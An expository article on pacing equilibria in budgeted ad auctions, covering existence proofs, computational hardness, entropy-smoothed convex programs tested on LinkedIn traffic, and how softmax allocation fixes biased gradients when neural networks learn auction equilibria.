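Bidding one's full value until the money runs out is wasteful. Conitzer, Kroer and colleagues (2019), in *Multiplicative Pacing Equilibria in Auction Markets*, give the example of an advertiser who values every impression at $5 and has $10 to spend across several second-price auctions. If she bids $5, she spends her $10 on the first six impressions, which are worth $30 to her, and gains $20. If she bids $2, she loses the expensive auctions but wins seven cheaper ones for the same $10, and gains $25.

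Many platforms therefore multiply all of an advertiser's bids by the same number between 0 and 1, called the pacing multiplier. In second-price auctions, no other way of bidding does better. An advertiser with a limited budget should buy the impressions that give the most value per dollar, and a multiplier of α buys exactly those that cost less than α times their value, plus perhaps some that cost exactly that much.

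### Pacing equilibrium and its two jumps

Let advertiser i value item j at vᵢⱼ and have a budget of Bᵢ. Values add up across items, and the advertiser bids αᵢvᵢⱼ on each one. A pacing equilibrium consists of a multiplier for everyone, prices, and the fraction of each item that each advertiser receives, such that

- only the highest bidders for an item receive any of it, and together they take all of it;
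- winners pay the auction's price, which in a second-price auction is the highest rival bid;
- nobody spends more than their budget;
- anyone who spends less than their budget has a multiplier of 1.

It isn't obvious that such multipliers exist. If one advertiser bids less, a rival may win more impressions and have to bid less too, or may pay less for the same impressions and be able to bid more.

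An example from Conitzer and colleagues has two items. Gita values the first at $1 and the second at 50 cents, and has 50 cents to spend. Hugo values them at 50 cents and 12.5 cents and has no budget limit, so his multiplier is 1. Overspending counts as an infinite loss. Gita's payoff depends on her multiplier as follows:

| Gita's multiplier | She wins | She pays | Her payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
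| Slightly below 1/2 | Item 2 | 12.5 cents | 37.5 cents |
| Exactly 1/2 | Item 2 and 3/4 of item 1 | 50 cents | 75 cents |
| Slightly above 1/2 | Both items | 62.5 cents | −∞ |

The payoff jumps because Gita's bid passes Hugo's on item 1, and again because her spending passes her budget.

The middle row is an equilibrium only if Gita gets exactly three quarters of item 1. If tied bidders always got equal shares, she would spend 37.5 cents at a multiplier of 1/2 and have money left. At any lower multiplier she would spend even less, and at any higher one she would overspend, so with equal sharing this market has no pacing equilibrium.

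Unlike in auctions without budgets, ties are common here even when values are continuous, because a budgeted bidder's multiplier often stops rising exactly where her bid equals a rival's.

### The smoothed pacing game

Conitzer and colleagues prove that every second-price market of this kind has a pacing equilibrium. They first change the game so that nothing jumps. For a small number ε > 0, they make five changes:

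1. **Bidders close to the top share the item.** If the highest bid is b*, everyone who bids more than b* − ε gets a share proportional to the excess over b* − ε. With ε = 10 cents, bids of $1.00, 95 cents and 85 cents have excesses of 10, 5 and 0, so the shares are 2/3, 1/3 and 0. A falling bid now loses its share gradually.
2. **The price is the highest rival bid minus ε.** Someone can now win a share with slightly less than the top bid, and this discount ensures that they never pay more than they bid.
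3. **An artificial bidder offers 2ε for every item.** After the discount, every item still costs at least ε. If M is the most that all the goods could be worth to any bidder, an extra dollar of spending therefore buys at most M/ε of value.
4. **Overspending costs H for every dollar over budget, instead of an infinite amount.** The payoff is then continuous where the budget runs out. Choosing H > M/ε makes overspending unprofitable, which no finite penalty could guarantee if items were almost free.
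5. **Everyone buys αᵢ units of an artificial good that costs ε per unit and is worth 2ε.** Anyone with money left now strictly gains by raising their multiplier. Without this good, a bidder who wins nothing even at a multiplier of 1 would be just as happy with a lower one, which the definition of equilibrium doesn't allow.

Each player chooses a multiplier from the compact, convex interval [0, 1], and payoffs are continuous. Payoffs are also quasiconcave in a bidder's own multiplier, because as she raises it, she buys more at prices below her values and her payoff grows until her budget runs out. After that, the penalty outweighs the value of anything more she buys. The Debreu-Glicksberg-Fan theorem therefore guarantees that the smoothed game has a pure equilibrium.

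Now let ε shrink to zero and H grow without bound, keeping H above M/ε. The equilibrium multipliers, shares and prices all stay within fixed bounds, so they converge along some subsequence. The limit satisfies each part of the definition:

- A bidder whose bid is below the top by a fixed amount gets nothing once ε is smaller than that amount. The artificial bidder eventually gets nothing either.
- The discount vanishes, so each winner pays the highest rival bid.
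- If somebody overspent by a fixed amount in the limit, the penalty would eventually exceed everything they could gain, and they would have done better with a multiplier of zero.
- If somebody had money left and a multiplier below 1 in the limit, the same would be true shortly before the limit. They would then have gained by raising their multiplier and buying more of the artificial good.

In Gita's market, her bid for item 1 is about 2ε/3 above Hugo's, so the excesses are ε and ε/3 and she gets three quarters of the item. As ε shrinks, both bids approach 50 cents. In the limit they tie, and the bids alone no longer determine how to divide the item. But the shares also converge, and the limiting division makes Gita spend exactly her budget. The proof therefore has to determine the division of tied items together with the multipliers, as Simon and Zame do with tie-breaking rules.

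Each multiplier in a pacing equilibrium is a best reply given the current prices, but Conitzer and colleagues explain that the result is not quite a Nash equilibrium, because no advertiser chooses how tied items are divided. An advertiser could also raise a losing bid to increase a rival's costs, which could benefit the advertiser if the platform drops rivals from some auctions when they run out of money.

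### When it makes sense to split an item

This proof works because it treats an indivisible good as divisible. The earlier market with one good and two budgets of 1/2 had no clearing price, but it has a pacing equilibrium. If each buyer values the good at 10 and has a multiplier of 0.1, both bid 1, and each pays 1/2 for half of the good.

For ads, Conitzer and colleagues suggest treating an item as a type of impression and its units as individual impressions. If item 1 stands for 1,000 similar page views, Gita wins 750 of them. She can do this by bidding slightly more than Hugo on those 750 and slightly less on the rest. In practice this tends to happen by itself, because multipliers fluctuate during the day. Each impression costs a twentieth of a cent, so rounding to whole impressions barely affects her spending.

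If the item is a single impression, three quarters of it can only mean a 75% chance of winning. Gita then pays 62.5 cents with probability 3/4 and 12.5 cents with probability 1/4. She spends 50 cents on average, but she exceeds her budget three times out of four.

Splitting is therefore a good approximation when there are many nearly identical impressions and each costs little relative to the budget. It also requires that a buyer's value for a bundle equal the sum of their values for the items in it. A buyer who wants two concert seats or none doesn't meet this condition, because one seat alone is worth nothing to them, however many concerts there are.

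### Several equilibria that are hard to find

A second-price market can have several pacing equilibria, and the seller may care a great deal which one occurs. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with three advertisers and four items. Advertisers 1 and 2 have budgets of $1, and advertiser 3 has $100. Their values are:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertiser 1 | $100 | $1 | $99 | $100 |
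| Advertiser 2 | $1 | $100 | $99 | $0 |
| Advertiser 3 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $100 |

In one equilibrium, advertiser 2 has a multiplier of 0.01 and the others are unpaced. Advertiser 1 faces almost no competition and buys item 1 for 1 cent and item 3 for 99 cents. Advertiser 2 buys item 2 for $1. Advertiser 1 also bids $100 for item 4, so advertiser 3 pays $100 for it. Total revenue is $102.

In another equilibrium, advertiser 1 has a multiplier of 0.01. Advertiser 2 now buys items 2 and 3 for $1 in total, and advertiser 1 buys item 1 for $1. Advertiser 1 bids only $1 for item 4, so advertiser 3 gets it for $1. Total revenue is $3.

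Conitzer and colleagues found that multiple equilibria were very rare in the random markets they generated. But even a unique equilibrium can be sensitive to small changes. In another of their examples, cutting one advertiser's budget from $1.01 to $0.99 reduces revenue from $101 to at most $2. Before the cut, her high losing bid on one item had set the price her rival paid. The smoothing proves that an equilibrium exists for each list of budgets, but it doesn't make the equilibrium vary smoothly with them.

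Letting the advertisers adjust their multipliers in turn isn't a reliable way to find an equilibrium. In a market with three advertisers and six items, Conitzer and colleagues start every multiplier at 1 and repeatedly compute best replies. After five rounds, every multiplier is back at 1, although the market has an equilibrium.

No other method is likely to be fast in every market. *The Complexity of Pacing for Second-Price Auctions* (Chen, Kroer and Kumar, 2021) proves that finding an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete when the permitted error shrinks as the market grows. *Constant Inapproximability of Pacing Equilibria in Second-Price Auctions* (2025) proves that the problem is still PPAD-hard for any constant error γ below 1/3, and *Tight Inapproximability of Pacing and Throttling Equilibria in Second-Price Auctions* (2026) extends this to every γ below 1. The requirement is meaningless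 at an error of 1, so allowing a larger error doesn't make the problem tractable.

### Random bids and other payment rules

Afiouni and Kroer (2026), in *Pacing Equilibria in Abstract Mechanisms*, use a different kind of smoothing to prove existence for a wide range of allocation and payment rules. The mechanism multiplies each bid by a random number drawn uniformly from [1 − δ, 1]. With δ = 0.2, a paced bid of $1 becomes a random bid between 80 cents and $1. Against a fixed rival bid of 90 cents, it wins half the time. A paced bid of $1.01 wins about 54% of the time, so a small increase no longer shifts the whole item from one bidder to the other. Dasgupta and Maskin's proof spreads out bids in much the same way, except that the players themselves choose to randomise.

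The theorem's main condition on payments is that a buyer never pays less when rivals lower their bids and the buyer's own bid stays the same. First-price auctions satisfy this condition because lower rival bids let the buyer win more often at the same price. Second-price auctions violate it because a winner pays less when the runner-up bids less. Conitzer and colleagues' proof covers exactly that case, so neither result is a special case of the other.

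In one first-price auction, Ines values an item at $1 and has a budget of 10 cents, while Jon values it at 50 cents and has a budget of $1. Jon can never spend his whole budget, so his multiplier must be 1 and he bids 50 cents. If Ines bids more than that, she overspends. If she bids less, she spends nothing, and her multiplier is lower than it needs to be. In equilibrium, she must therefore tie with Jon and receive exactly one fifth of the item. There is no equilibrium if Ines wins all ties, if Jon does, or if they share equally.

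Afiouni and Kroer's proof has four steps:

1. **Combine affordable lists of multipliers.** Take two lists at which everyone stays within budget, and give each buyer the higher of their two multipliers. Each buyer then bids as they did in one of the lists, against rivals who bid at least as much as they did there. By the condition on payments, no buyer pays more than before, so the combined list is affordable too.
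2. **Find the greatest affordable list.** Without smoothing, there may not be one. If Ines wins all ties, she can afford every multiplier below 1/2 but not 1/2 itself. With random bids, expected payments are continuous, so the set of affordable lists contains its boundary and has a greatest member.
3. **Show that this list is an equilibrium.** If a buyer had money left and a multiplier below 1, a slightly higher multiplier would still be affordable for that buyer, and the others would pay no more than before. The list would then not be the greatest.
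4. **Let δ go to zero.** The multipliers, allocations and payments converge along some subsequence.

The limit is an average of outcomes that the original mechanism produces at bids arbitrarily close to the limiting ones. Afiouni and Kroer count any such average as a way of breaking ties, and conclude that the original mechanism has a pacing equilibrium under some tie-breaking rule. In the example with Ines and Jon, Ines's probability of winning under the random bids approaches 1/5. If her budget were 20 cents, it would approach 2/5, so the tie-breaking rule that gives an equilibrium depends on the budgets.

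Other properties carry over from the smoothed auction to the original only with extra assumptions about payments under the chosen tie-breaking rule. The equilibrium multipliers are unique if raising the multipliers of any group of buyers who pay something always raises the group's total payment. If, in addition, total revenue never falls when bids rise, the equilibrium has the highest revenue of all lists of multipliers that keep every buyer within budget.

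### The convex program for first-price pacing

In a first-price auction, a bidder with a multiplier of 1 bids their full value and gains nothing by winning. Such a bidder would usually do better by bidding less, so a first-price pacing equilibrium is not a Nash equilibrium. When each auction sells one item, the pacing equilibrium is a competitive equilibrium among buyers who may buy fractions of items.

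This connection makes first-price pacing much easier to compute. *Pacing Equilibrium in First-Price Auction Markets* (2018) shows that the equilibria are exactly the solutions of a convex program that economists already used to find competitive equilibria, the Eisenberg-Gale program. In terms of multipliers, the program is to minimise

Σⱼ maxᵢ αᵢvᵢⱼ − Σᵢ Bᵢ log αᵢ, with 0 < αᵢ ≤ 1 for every i.

The first sum is the revenue if every item sells for the highest paced bid. The second keeps multipliers from falling to zero. Suppose one advertiser raises all their bids by 1%. The first sum then grows by about 1% of what the advertiser spends, and the second reduces the total by about 1% of their budget. The slope of the objective with respect to log αᵢ is therefore

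(what advertiser i spends) − Bᵢ.

At the minimum, this slope is zero if αᵢ is below 1, so the advertiser spends the whole budget. If αᵢ is 1, the slope may be negative, and then the advertiser has money left. These are the conditions for a pacing equilibrium. The logarithm makes the objective strictly convex in the multipliers, so the equilibrium multipliers are unique, unlike in second-price auctions.

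But the slope still jumps when two bids cross. With Jon at 50 cents, Ines's slope is 0 − 10 = −10 cents when she bids less than he does, and about 50 − 10 = 40 cents when she bids slightly more. The slope skips zero, so the minimum is at the kink at 50 cents. A simple algorithm that raises bids when the slope is negative and lowers them when it is positive moves Ines's bid back and forth across 50 cents. Even if her bid reached exactly 50 cents, the algorithm would still have to compute her share of the item, which is one fifth.

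Second-price auctions don't have this slope. In *Computing Multi-Slot First-Price Pacing Equilibria at Scale via Entropic Smoothing*, Xie, Tu and colleagues (2026) point out that a winner who bids $10 against a runner-up at $5 pays $5, and would still pay $5 with a bid of $8 or $12. Spending stays flat until two bids cross and then jumps, so an algorithm has little information about which way to move. Xie and colleagues know of no convex function whose slope is spending minus budget in this case, though they don't prove that none exists.

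### Softmax and the entropy repair

When each auction sells one item, softmax removes the jump. It gives a bidder with paced bid sᵢ the share

exp(sᵢ/T) / Σₖ exp(sₖ/T),

where T > 0 is the temperature. This corresponds to replacing the highest bid in the convex program with T log Σₖ exp(sₖ/T). The slope is still spending minus budget, but with spending calculated from the softmax shares, which vary smoothly.

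Smoothing also shifts the equilibrium. At a temperature of 5 cents, Ines spends her 10 cents by bidding about 43.9 cents and winning about 23% of the item. Her bid rises to about 48.6 cents at a temperature of 1 cent and about 49.9 cents at 0.1 cents. The error falls roughly in proportion to the temperature, and her share approaches one fifth.

A page in a feed often has room for several adverts, with at most one from each advertising campaign. Softmax doesn't work here because its shares add up to 1. If there are five slots and five equally high bids far above the rest, all five campaigns should get a slot, but softmax gives each about a fifth of one. Multiplying the shares by the number of slots can give a campaign more than one slot. With two slots, bids of 3, 1 and 1 and a temperature of 1, the highest bidder's share is 0.79, which becomes 1.57 slots.

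Xie and colleagues instead choose shares p₁, p₂, ... that maximise

Σᵢ pᵢsᵢ + T Σᵢ H(pᵢ), where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p),

subject to the shares adding up to the number of slots, K. H is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p. It is zero when p is 0 or 1 and largest at 1/2, so the second term rewards intermediate shares, while no share can exceed 1. The solution is

pᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sᵢ − c)/T)),

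where the threshold c is the same for every campaign and makes the shares add up to K. Campaigns well above the threshold get almost a whole slot, and those well below it get almost nothing. For bids of 3, 1 and 1 with two slots and T = 1, the threshold is about 0.8, and the shares are 0.90, 0.55 and 0.55. As the temperature falls, they approach 1, 1/2 and 1/2.

The slope of the smoothed program again equals spending minus budget. Each page view requires only its own threshold, so a computer can find millions of thresholds in parallel.

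Xie and colleagues also bound the error that smoothing causes. Let αᵢ* be the equilibrium multipliers without smoothing and αᵢ(T) those with it. Then

Σᵢ Bᵢ (αᵢ(T) − αᵢ*)² ≤ 4Γ,

where Γ is at most the sum of T·K·(1 + log(M/K)) over all page views, and M is now the number of campaigns competing for the view. The smoothed objective is never below the original one and never more than Γ above it. Its minimiser therefore comes within Γ of the original minimum. Because the logarithm makes the original objective curve upwards at a known minimum rate, a point that is nearly as low as the minimum must also be close to it. Γ is proportional to T, so the error in the multipliers shrinks at least as fast as √T. Xie and colleagues checked these proofs in the proof language Lean.

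The bound is loose. In ten artificial markets small enough to solve exactly, the error was roughly proportional to T, as it is for Ines. At the lowest temperature used in the production test described below, the smoothed bids differed from the exact ones by a median of 0.47%, and by 12% for the worst campaign. At a temperature ten times lower, these figures fell to 0.07% and 2.2%.

In an equilibrium with several slots, two winners on the same page can pay different prices for equally good slots, and the one who pays more would rather have the cheaper slot. The outcome is therefore not a competitive equilibrium in general, but Afiouni and Kroer prove that the convex program still describes it. Their result covers every mechanism that chooses the allocation with the highest total paced bid and charges winners what they bid, provided the set of possible allocations is convex.

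### A test on a day of LinkedIn adverts

Xie and colleagues, who work at LinkedIn, tested the method on traffic from its feed. They wanted to know what each campaign would have paid per click, or per thousand impressions, if every bid had been at equilibrium. A platform could compare this price with the actual one to see whether a campaign is expensive because of real competition or because of poor pacing.

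Each test market consists of one day of page views, sampled at an undisclosed rate. All campaigns start at their maximum bids and together overspend about sixfold. In each iteration, the program calculates what every campaign would spend, then raises the bids of those that spend too little and lowers the bids of those that spend too much. The update includes momentum, so each change continues partly in the direction of the previous one. The temperature starts high and falls over the first 80 iterations to 1% of the typical spread of bids within a page view.

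The program may stop once the temperature has reached its final value and the following have held for ten iterations in a row:

- at least 99.99% of active campaigns spend within 1% of their budgets, where a campaign is active if it wins something and bids below its maximum;
- the average deviation from budget is below 0.01%, with similar limits on larger deviations;
- no campaign at its maximum bid spends more than its budget.

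On the main test day, the program met this rule after 174 iterations, which took about a minute on four graphics processors. Xie and colleagues then repeated the test on 23 consecutive days. On 14 of them, the program met the rule within 200 iterations. On the other nine, it met every condition except the last within 165 iterations. The last condition failed because one to four campaigns at their maximum bids overspent by up to seven millionths of their budgets. This overspending is harmless, but the claim that the program succeeded within 200 iterations on every day is true only if it is ignored.

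A smoothed market can match budgets perfectly at slightly wrong bids, so Xie and colleagues calculate a certificate for the final bids. The convex program has a companion maximisation problem over allocations, and any feasible allocation gives a lower bound on the program's minimum. The gap between this bound and the unsmoothed objective at the final bids limits how far the multipliers can be from the exact equilibrium. On the 23 days, the certified error was between 1.9% and 2.8% of the multipliers' size. This is a budget-weighted average, so individual campaigns may be further off.

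To isolate the effect of smoothing, Xie and colleagues ran the same update with the original rule, which gives the slots to the highest bidders outright. They also tested two other methods. PACE, from *Online Market Equilibrium with Application to Fair Division* (2021), uses the original rule but sets each multiplier from the average value that the campaign has received so far. The other method uses random bids like Afiouni and Kroer's, with δ = 0.2, and moves each multiplier up or down by a fixed percentage. The results for the main test day after 800 iterations were:

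| Method | Campaigns within 1% of budget | Certificate gap, as a share of total budget |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy smoothing | 100% | 0.0062% |
| Same update, original rule | 44.0% | 0.14% |
| PACE, original rule | 68.3% | 0.0067% |
| Random bids, 1% steps | 2.3% | 1.3% |

With the same update and the original rule, bids never settled. Without momentum, some bids followed a sawtooth pattern. A campaign would lose a block of close auctions, spend too little and raise its bid in one large step. It would then win them all back, overspend and lower its bid in several small steps. Momentum made these swings slower and larger. Ines's bid would cycle the same way around Jon's bid of 50 cents.

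PACE found good bids without smoothing. Its bids differed from the smoothed ones by a median of only 0.2%, and on one of the three days that Xie and colleagues compared, its certificate was slightly better. But almost a third of its campaigns still missed their budgets by more than 1%, because the original rule doesn't split slots between nearly tied campaigns. The random bids did poorly on both measures, at least partly because δ = 0.2 is a large perturbation. They settle near the equilibrium of the perturbed auctions, where bids differ from the smoothed ones by a median of 17 to 18%.

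At the final temperature, most page views have a clear set of winners. In a sample from the main test day, 18% of page views gave more than a hundredth of a slot to campaigns outside the top K, and all of these views were close to a tie. A campaign with a share of 0.6 in such a view has a 60% chance of appearing in it. Over many views, its spending will be close to the average the program calculates.

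The model assumes first-price payment, whatever auction the platform runs, because this makes the equilibrium computable. It also treats all slots on a page as equally good and needs the whole day's traffic in advance, so it can't set bids during the day. When Xie and colleagues recomputed the equilibrium on random subsamples of the traffic, bids changed by only about 1% for campaigns with plenty of impressions but were noisy for campaigns with few.

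## Why gradients mislead learners in auctions, and how soft allocation repairs them

An advertiser who uses pacing needs only one number, the multiplier, but a bidder in a Bayes-Nash equilibrium needs a whole bid function. Economists have formulas for these functions in only a few auctions. Bichler, Fichtl and colleagues note in *Learning Equilibria in Symmetric Auction Games using Artificial Neural Networks* that no formula is known when three identical items are sold to three bidders. In 2021 they proposed letting programs learn the functions by bidding against each other.

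Each program represents its bid function by a neural network, a flexible formula that turns a value into a bid using many adjustable numbers called parameters. In every round, the computer simulates a large batch of auctions and estimates how each bidder's expected utility would change if each of its parameters rose slightly. These rates of change form the gradient. All bidders then move their parameters a small step in the direction that increases their own utility.

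By the chain rule, a parameter's effect on utility is its effect on the bid multiplied by the bid's effect on utility. The network's formula gives the effect on the bid. The usual way of estimating the bid's effect on utility goes wrong when the item is indivisible.

### The term that sampling leaves out

As before, a first-price bidder with value v who bids b has an interim utility of (v − b)G(b), where G(b) is the probability that the highest rival bid is below b. If g(b) is the density of that rival bid, the slope of interim utility is

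(v − b)g(b) − G(b).

The first term is the gain from winning more often. A slightly higher bid wins some auctions in which a rival was just ahead, and each yields v − b. The second term is the cost of paying slightly more in the auctions the bidder was already winning.

A program that doesn't have a formula for G can draw many rival bids at random, calculate the slope of the ex post utility for each one, and take the average. Away from the jump where the bid passes the rival's, this slope is −1 if the bidder wins and 0 if the bidder loses. The average is therefore

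−G(b).

This includes the cost of bidding more but not the gain from winning more often.

Suppose the bidder's value is 0.8, the rival's bid is uniform on [0, 0.5], and the bidder currently bids 0.3. Then G(0.3) = 0.6 and g(0.3) = 2, so the true slope is 0.5 × 2 − 0.6 = 0.4, while the sampled slope is −0.6. In 1,000 auctions, a bid of 0.30 wins about 600. Raising it to 0.31 costs 0.01 more in each of those, or 6 in total, but wins about 20 more auctions with a gain of 0.49 each, or 9.8 in total. The sampled slope includes the loss of 6 but not the gain of 9.8.

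The best bid is 0.4, where the true slope is zero. If the learner changes its bid by a tenth of the true slope each round, the bid goes from 0.3 to 0.34, then 0.364, and approaches 0.4. If it uses the sampled slope instead, the bid goes from 0.3 to 0.24, then 0.192, and approaches zero. Drawing more rival bids doesn't help, because the estimate converges to the wrong number.

The rival in this example is playing an equilibrium strategy, since it is an equilibrium for two bidders with values uniform on [0, 1] to both bid half their value. Now suppose both bidders learn, each bidding θ times their value. The true slope of a bidder's expected utility with respect to their own θ is (1 − 2θ)/(3θ), which pushes θ towards 1/2 from either side. The sampled slope is −1/3 whatever θ is, so both bidders lower their bids at a steady rate until they bid zero. *Equilibrium Learning in Combinatorial Auctions*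 (Heidekrüger, Sutterer and colleagues, 2021) describes the same collapse.

In a second-price auction, where the winner's payment doesn't depend on their own bid, the sampled slope is always zero, although the true slope is (v − b)g(b). The learner's bids therefore stay wherever they start.

### An invalid exchange

Software for training neural networks normally computes gradients by backpropagation, which applies the chain rule to each simulated outcome and averages the results. This assumes that the slope of the average utility equals the average of the slopes. In symbols,

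d/db E[u] = E[du/db].

*Enabling First-Order Gradient-Based Learning for Equilibrium Computation in Markets* (Kohring, Pieroth and Bichler, 2023) traces the failure to the conditions of the Leibniz integral rule, which justifies exchanging the derivative and the expectation. One condition is that, for almost every draw of the rivals' values, utility is an absolutely continuous function of the bid, meaning that the change in utility between any two bids equals the integral of the slope between them.

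Ex post utility violates this condition. If a bidder with value 0.8 faces a rival bid of 0.3, raising the bid from 0.2 to 0.4 increases utility from 0 to 0.4. But the slope is 0 below 0.3 and −1 above it, so integrating it from 0.2 to 0.4 gives −0.1 and misses the jump of 0.5 at 0.3.

Averaging over the rival's possible bids smooths out the jumps, so average utility has a well-defined slope. The average of the slopes also exists, but it differs from the slope of average utility. A random rival bid has zero probability of exactly matching the learner's bid, so the sampled slopes leave out the jumps.

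### Estimates that only use the auction's results

Bichler and colleagues avoid the problem by never differentiating the auction. They use evolution strategies, which means adding random noise to a network's parameters and checking which changes increase utility.

To see why this works, treat the bid itself as the parameter and compare bids of 0.25 and 0.35 against the same rival bid. Dividing the difference in utility by the difference of 0.1 between the bids gives an estimate of the slope at 0.3:

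- If the rival bids below 0.25, both bids win, and the higher one pays 0.1 more. The estimate is −1, and this happens with probability 0.5.
- If the rival bids between 0.25 and 0.35, only the higher bid wins, for a gain of 0.45. The estimate is 4.5, with probability 0.2.
- If the rival bids above 0.35, both bids lose. The estimate is 0, with probability 0.3.

The average is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, the true slope. It now includes the gain from winning more often because the two bids are far enough apart for some rival bids to fall between them.

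If we compare 0.295 with 0.305 instead, a rival bid falls between them only 2% of the time, and the estimate is 49.5 when one does. The average is still 0.4, but reducing the noise in the parameters has raised the standard deviation of a single gradient estimate from about 2 to about 7.

Neural pseudogradient ascent, as Bichler and colleagues call their algorithm, repeats these steps:

1. Draw a batch of values for all bidders and calculate each bidder's average utility with the current networks.
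2. For each bidder, make P copies of the network, adding normally distributed noise εₚ with standard deviation σ to the parameters of copy p.
3. Let each copy bid against the rivals' current networks on the same batch. Let φₚ be its average utility minus that of the original network.
4. Estimate the gradient as (1/(σ²P)) Σₚ φₚεₚ. Noise that raised utility gets a positive weight, and noise that lowered it gets a negative one.
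5. Move every bidder's parameters a small step along their own estimate.

The algorithm needs only the results of auctions, so it works with almost any auction rules. Bichler and colleagues applied it to a model in which two local bidders each want one of two items and a global bidder wants both. Together the local bidders can beat the global one, but each hopes the other will bid high enough for both. Under a payment rule that governments have used to sell radio spectrum, the outcome is only about 84% efficient. The algorithm reproduced the known equilibria almost exactly. It also found equilibria for risk-averse bidders, for whom there was no formula, and efficiency rose to about 98% at the highest level of risk aversion.

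The disadvantage is the amount of computation required. By default, the algorithm tests 64 noisy copies of each bidder's network in every round. It tests them one after another, because a single large batch already fills the graphics processor's memory.

Martin and Sandholm (2024), in *Joint-perturbation simultaneous pseudo-gradient*, reduce the number of simulations needed when there are many bidders. The standard method changes one bidder's parameters at a time, so ten bidders require ten simulations for each set of noise. Martin and Sandholm add noise to every bidder's parameters at once and estimate all ten gradients from a single simulation. Bidder i's gradient estimate is its utility multiplied by its own noise and divided by σ. The rivals' noise also affects that utility, but it is independent of bidder i's noise, so its effect averages out.

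REINFORCE, an older method from reinforcement learning, randomises the bid instead of the parameters. The network returns the mean m and standard deviation s of a normal distribution, and the program draws a bid b from it. If the resulting utility is u, the estimated slope with respect to m is

u × (b − m)/s².

High-earning bids pull the mean toward themselves, whether they lie above or below it. Moving the derivative inside the average is valid here because the derivative applies to the probability of each bid, which varies smoothly, and not to the auction's result. Dasgupta and Maskin's existence theorem uses random bids for a similar reason.

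REINFORCE is fast because it needs only one evaluation per auction to estimate the gradient. But Kohring (2024) explains in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for the Computation of Market Equilibria* that the variance of these estimates explodes as the bidder's strategy becomes nearly pure. If bids have a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.05, a winning bid of 0.35 gives an estimate of 9, and a winning bid of 0.25 gives −11. If the standard deviation is 0.005, winning bids one standard deviation from the mean give estimates of 99 and −101, although the true slope is still 0.4. The equilibria of these auctions are pure, so the estimates get noisier as the learner approaches equilibrium.

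### Dividing the item by softmax

Kohring and colleagues change the auction instead of the estimator. They replace the usual allocation rule with softmax at temperature T, as in the previous section's single-slot ad auctions, so bidder i's share xᵢ is proportional to exp(bᵢ/T).

Payments must also be continuous, because in the original auction a bidder's payment jumps from zero to the full price when they win. Kohring and colleagues first add up everything the original auction would collect, which is the highest bid in a first-price auction and the second-highest in a second-price auction. Calling this total p, they charge each bidder p times their share. A bidder's utility is then

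(v − p)xᵢ.

In a first-price auction with soft allocation, a bidder who narrowly loses gets a little less than half the item and pays the same fraction of the winner's bid.

With a temperature of 0.01, a value of 0.8 and a bid of 0.3, the original and smoothed auctions compare as follows:

| Rival's bid | Original utility | Original slope | Share of the item | Smoothed utility | Smoothed slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
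| 0.20 | 0.50 | −1 | 0.99995 | 0.50 | −0.998 |
| 0.29 | 0.50 | −1 | 0.73 | 0.37 | 9.1 |
| 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 9.6 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.00005 | 0.00002 | 0.002 |

Almost nothing changes when the bids are far apart, but when they are close, a higher bid quickly increases the bidder's share, and the slope becomes large and positive. Averaged over all rival bids from 0 to 0.5, the smoothed slope is 0.40, the same as the true slope in the original auction, so backpropagation now moves the bid in the right direction.

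Smoothing can change utility a great deal in a single auction. Against a rival bid of 0.31, the bidder gets 0.13 instead of nothing. But smoothing lowers the utility of narrow wins and raises that of narrow losses, so the changes nearly cancel on average. In this example, the smoothed interim utility is only about 0.00016 below the original 0.30.

The cancellation fails at the edge of the rival's range of bids. A bidder with a value of 1 bids 0.5 in equilibrium and never loses narrowly in the original auction. Smoothing therefore only makes narrow wins worse, which reduces the bidder's utility by about 0.007.

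### What the theorems guarantee

Kohring and colleagues prove three main results about the smoothed auction, assuming in each that values and bids lie in bounded intervals and that the distribution of values has no atoms.

*The sampled gradient is correct on average.* This requires the price, bid functions and value densities to be Lipschitz continuous, meaning their slopes are bounded. The smoothed utility is then Lipschitz continuous too, so the Leibniz rule allows the derivative to be taken inside the expectation. This result is for the smoothed auction, whose gradient may differ from that of the original.

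*The error in expected utility is at most proportional to T.* The proof splits the rivals' bids into those that beat the bidder and those that don't. When the bidder loses, softmax still gives them part of the item, but this part shrinks exponentially as the gap between the bids grows. Its integral over all possible winning bids of a rival is at most T log 2. When the bidder wins against n − 1 rivals, softmax wrongly takes away part of the item, and this loss adds up to at most (n − 1)T.

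These bounds treat all rival bids as equally likely, so the proof must also limit how often rivals bid close to the bidder. It assumes that payments are bounded, that bid functions strictly increase with the bidder's value and are nowhere almost flat, and that the density of each bidder's value, conditional on the others' values, is bounded. A flat stretch in a bid function would create an atom in the bid distribution, and a bidder close to that atom would be in a near-tie with positive probability, however small T is. The density condition rules out perfectly correlated values. If the bid functions satisfy only a weaker version of the flatness condition, the error is still at most proportional to √T.

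*An approximate equilibrium of the smoothed auction is an approximate equilibrium of the original.* Suppose no bidder can gain more than ε on average by changing their strategy in the smoothed auction, and smoothing changes expected utility by at most KT for some constant K. Then a bidder who deviates in the original auction gains at most

ε + 2KT,

because smoothing can misstate the utility of the deviation by KT and the utility of the current strategy by another KT.

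This guarantee is an average over all the values a bidder might have, so a bidder with an unlikely value could gain more. K also depends on the strategies and grows as they become flatter, so one can calculate it only after learning. The networks in the experiments replace negative outputs with zero, so they can bid zero for a whole range of values, which violates the assumptions.

When the assumptions hold, the actual error can be much smaller than the bound. With two bidders, uniform values and a rival who bids half their value, the bound on the error in expected utility is about 3.4T, where T is the temperature, or 0.034 at T = 0.01. The exact error, averaged over the bidder's values, is about 0.0003.

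### Choosing the temperature

At a high temperature, softmax gives different bids nearly equal shares of the item. With T = 1, bidders who offer 0.3 and 0.2 receive 52% and 48%. Raising a bid then increases the bidder's share only slightly, and learners would find an equilibrium of an auction quite unlike the original.

At a very low temperature, the missing term depends on the few simulated auctions in which the rival's bid almost equals the learner's. In the running example, the standard deviation of a single smoothed slope is about 2.8 when T = 0.01 and about 9 when T = 0.001. In a batch of 262,144 auctions, about 10,000 rival bids fall within 0.01 of the learner's bid, but only about one falls within a millionth of it. If T were a millionth, most batches would give a slope close to −0.6, and occasionally a batch would give a very large positive slope.

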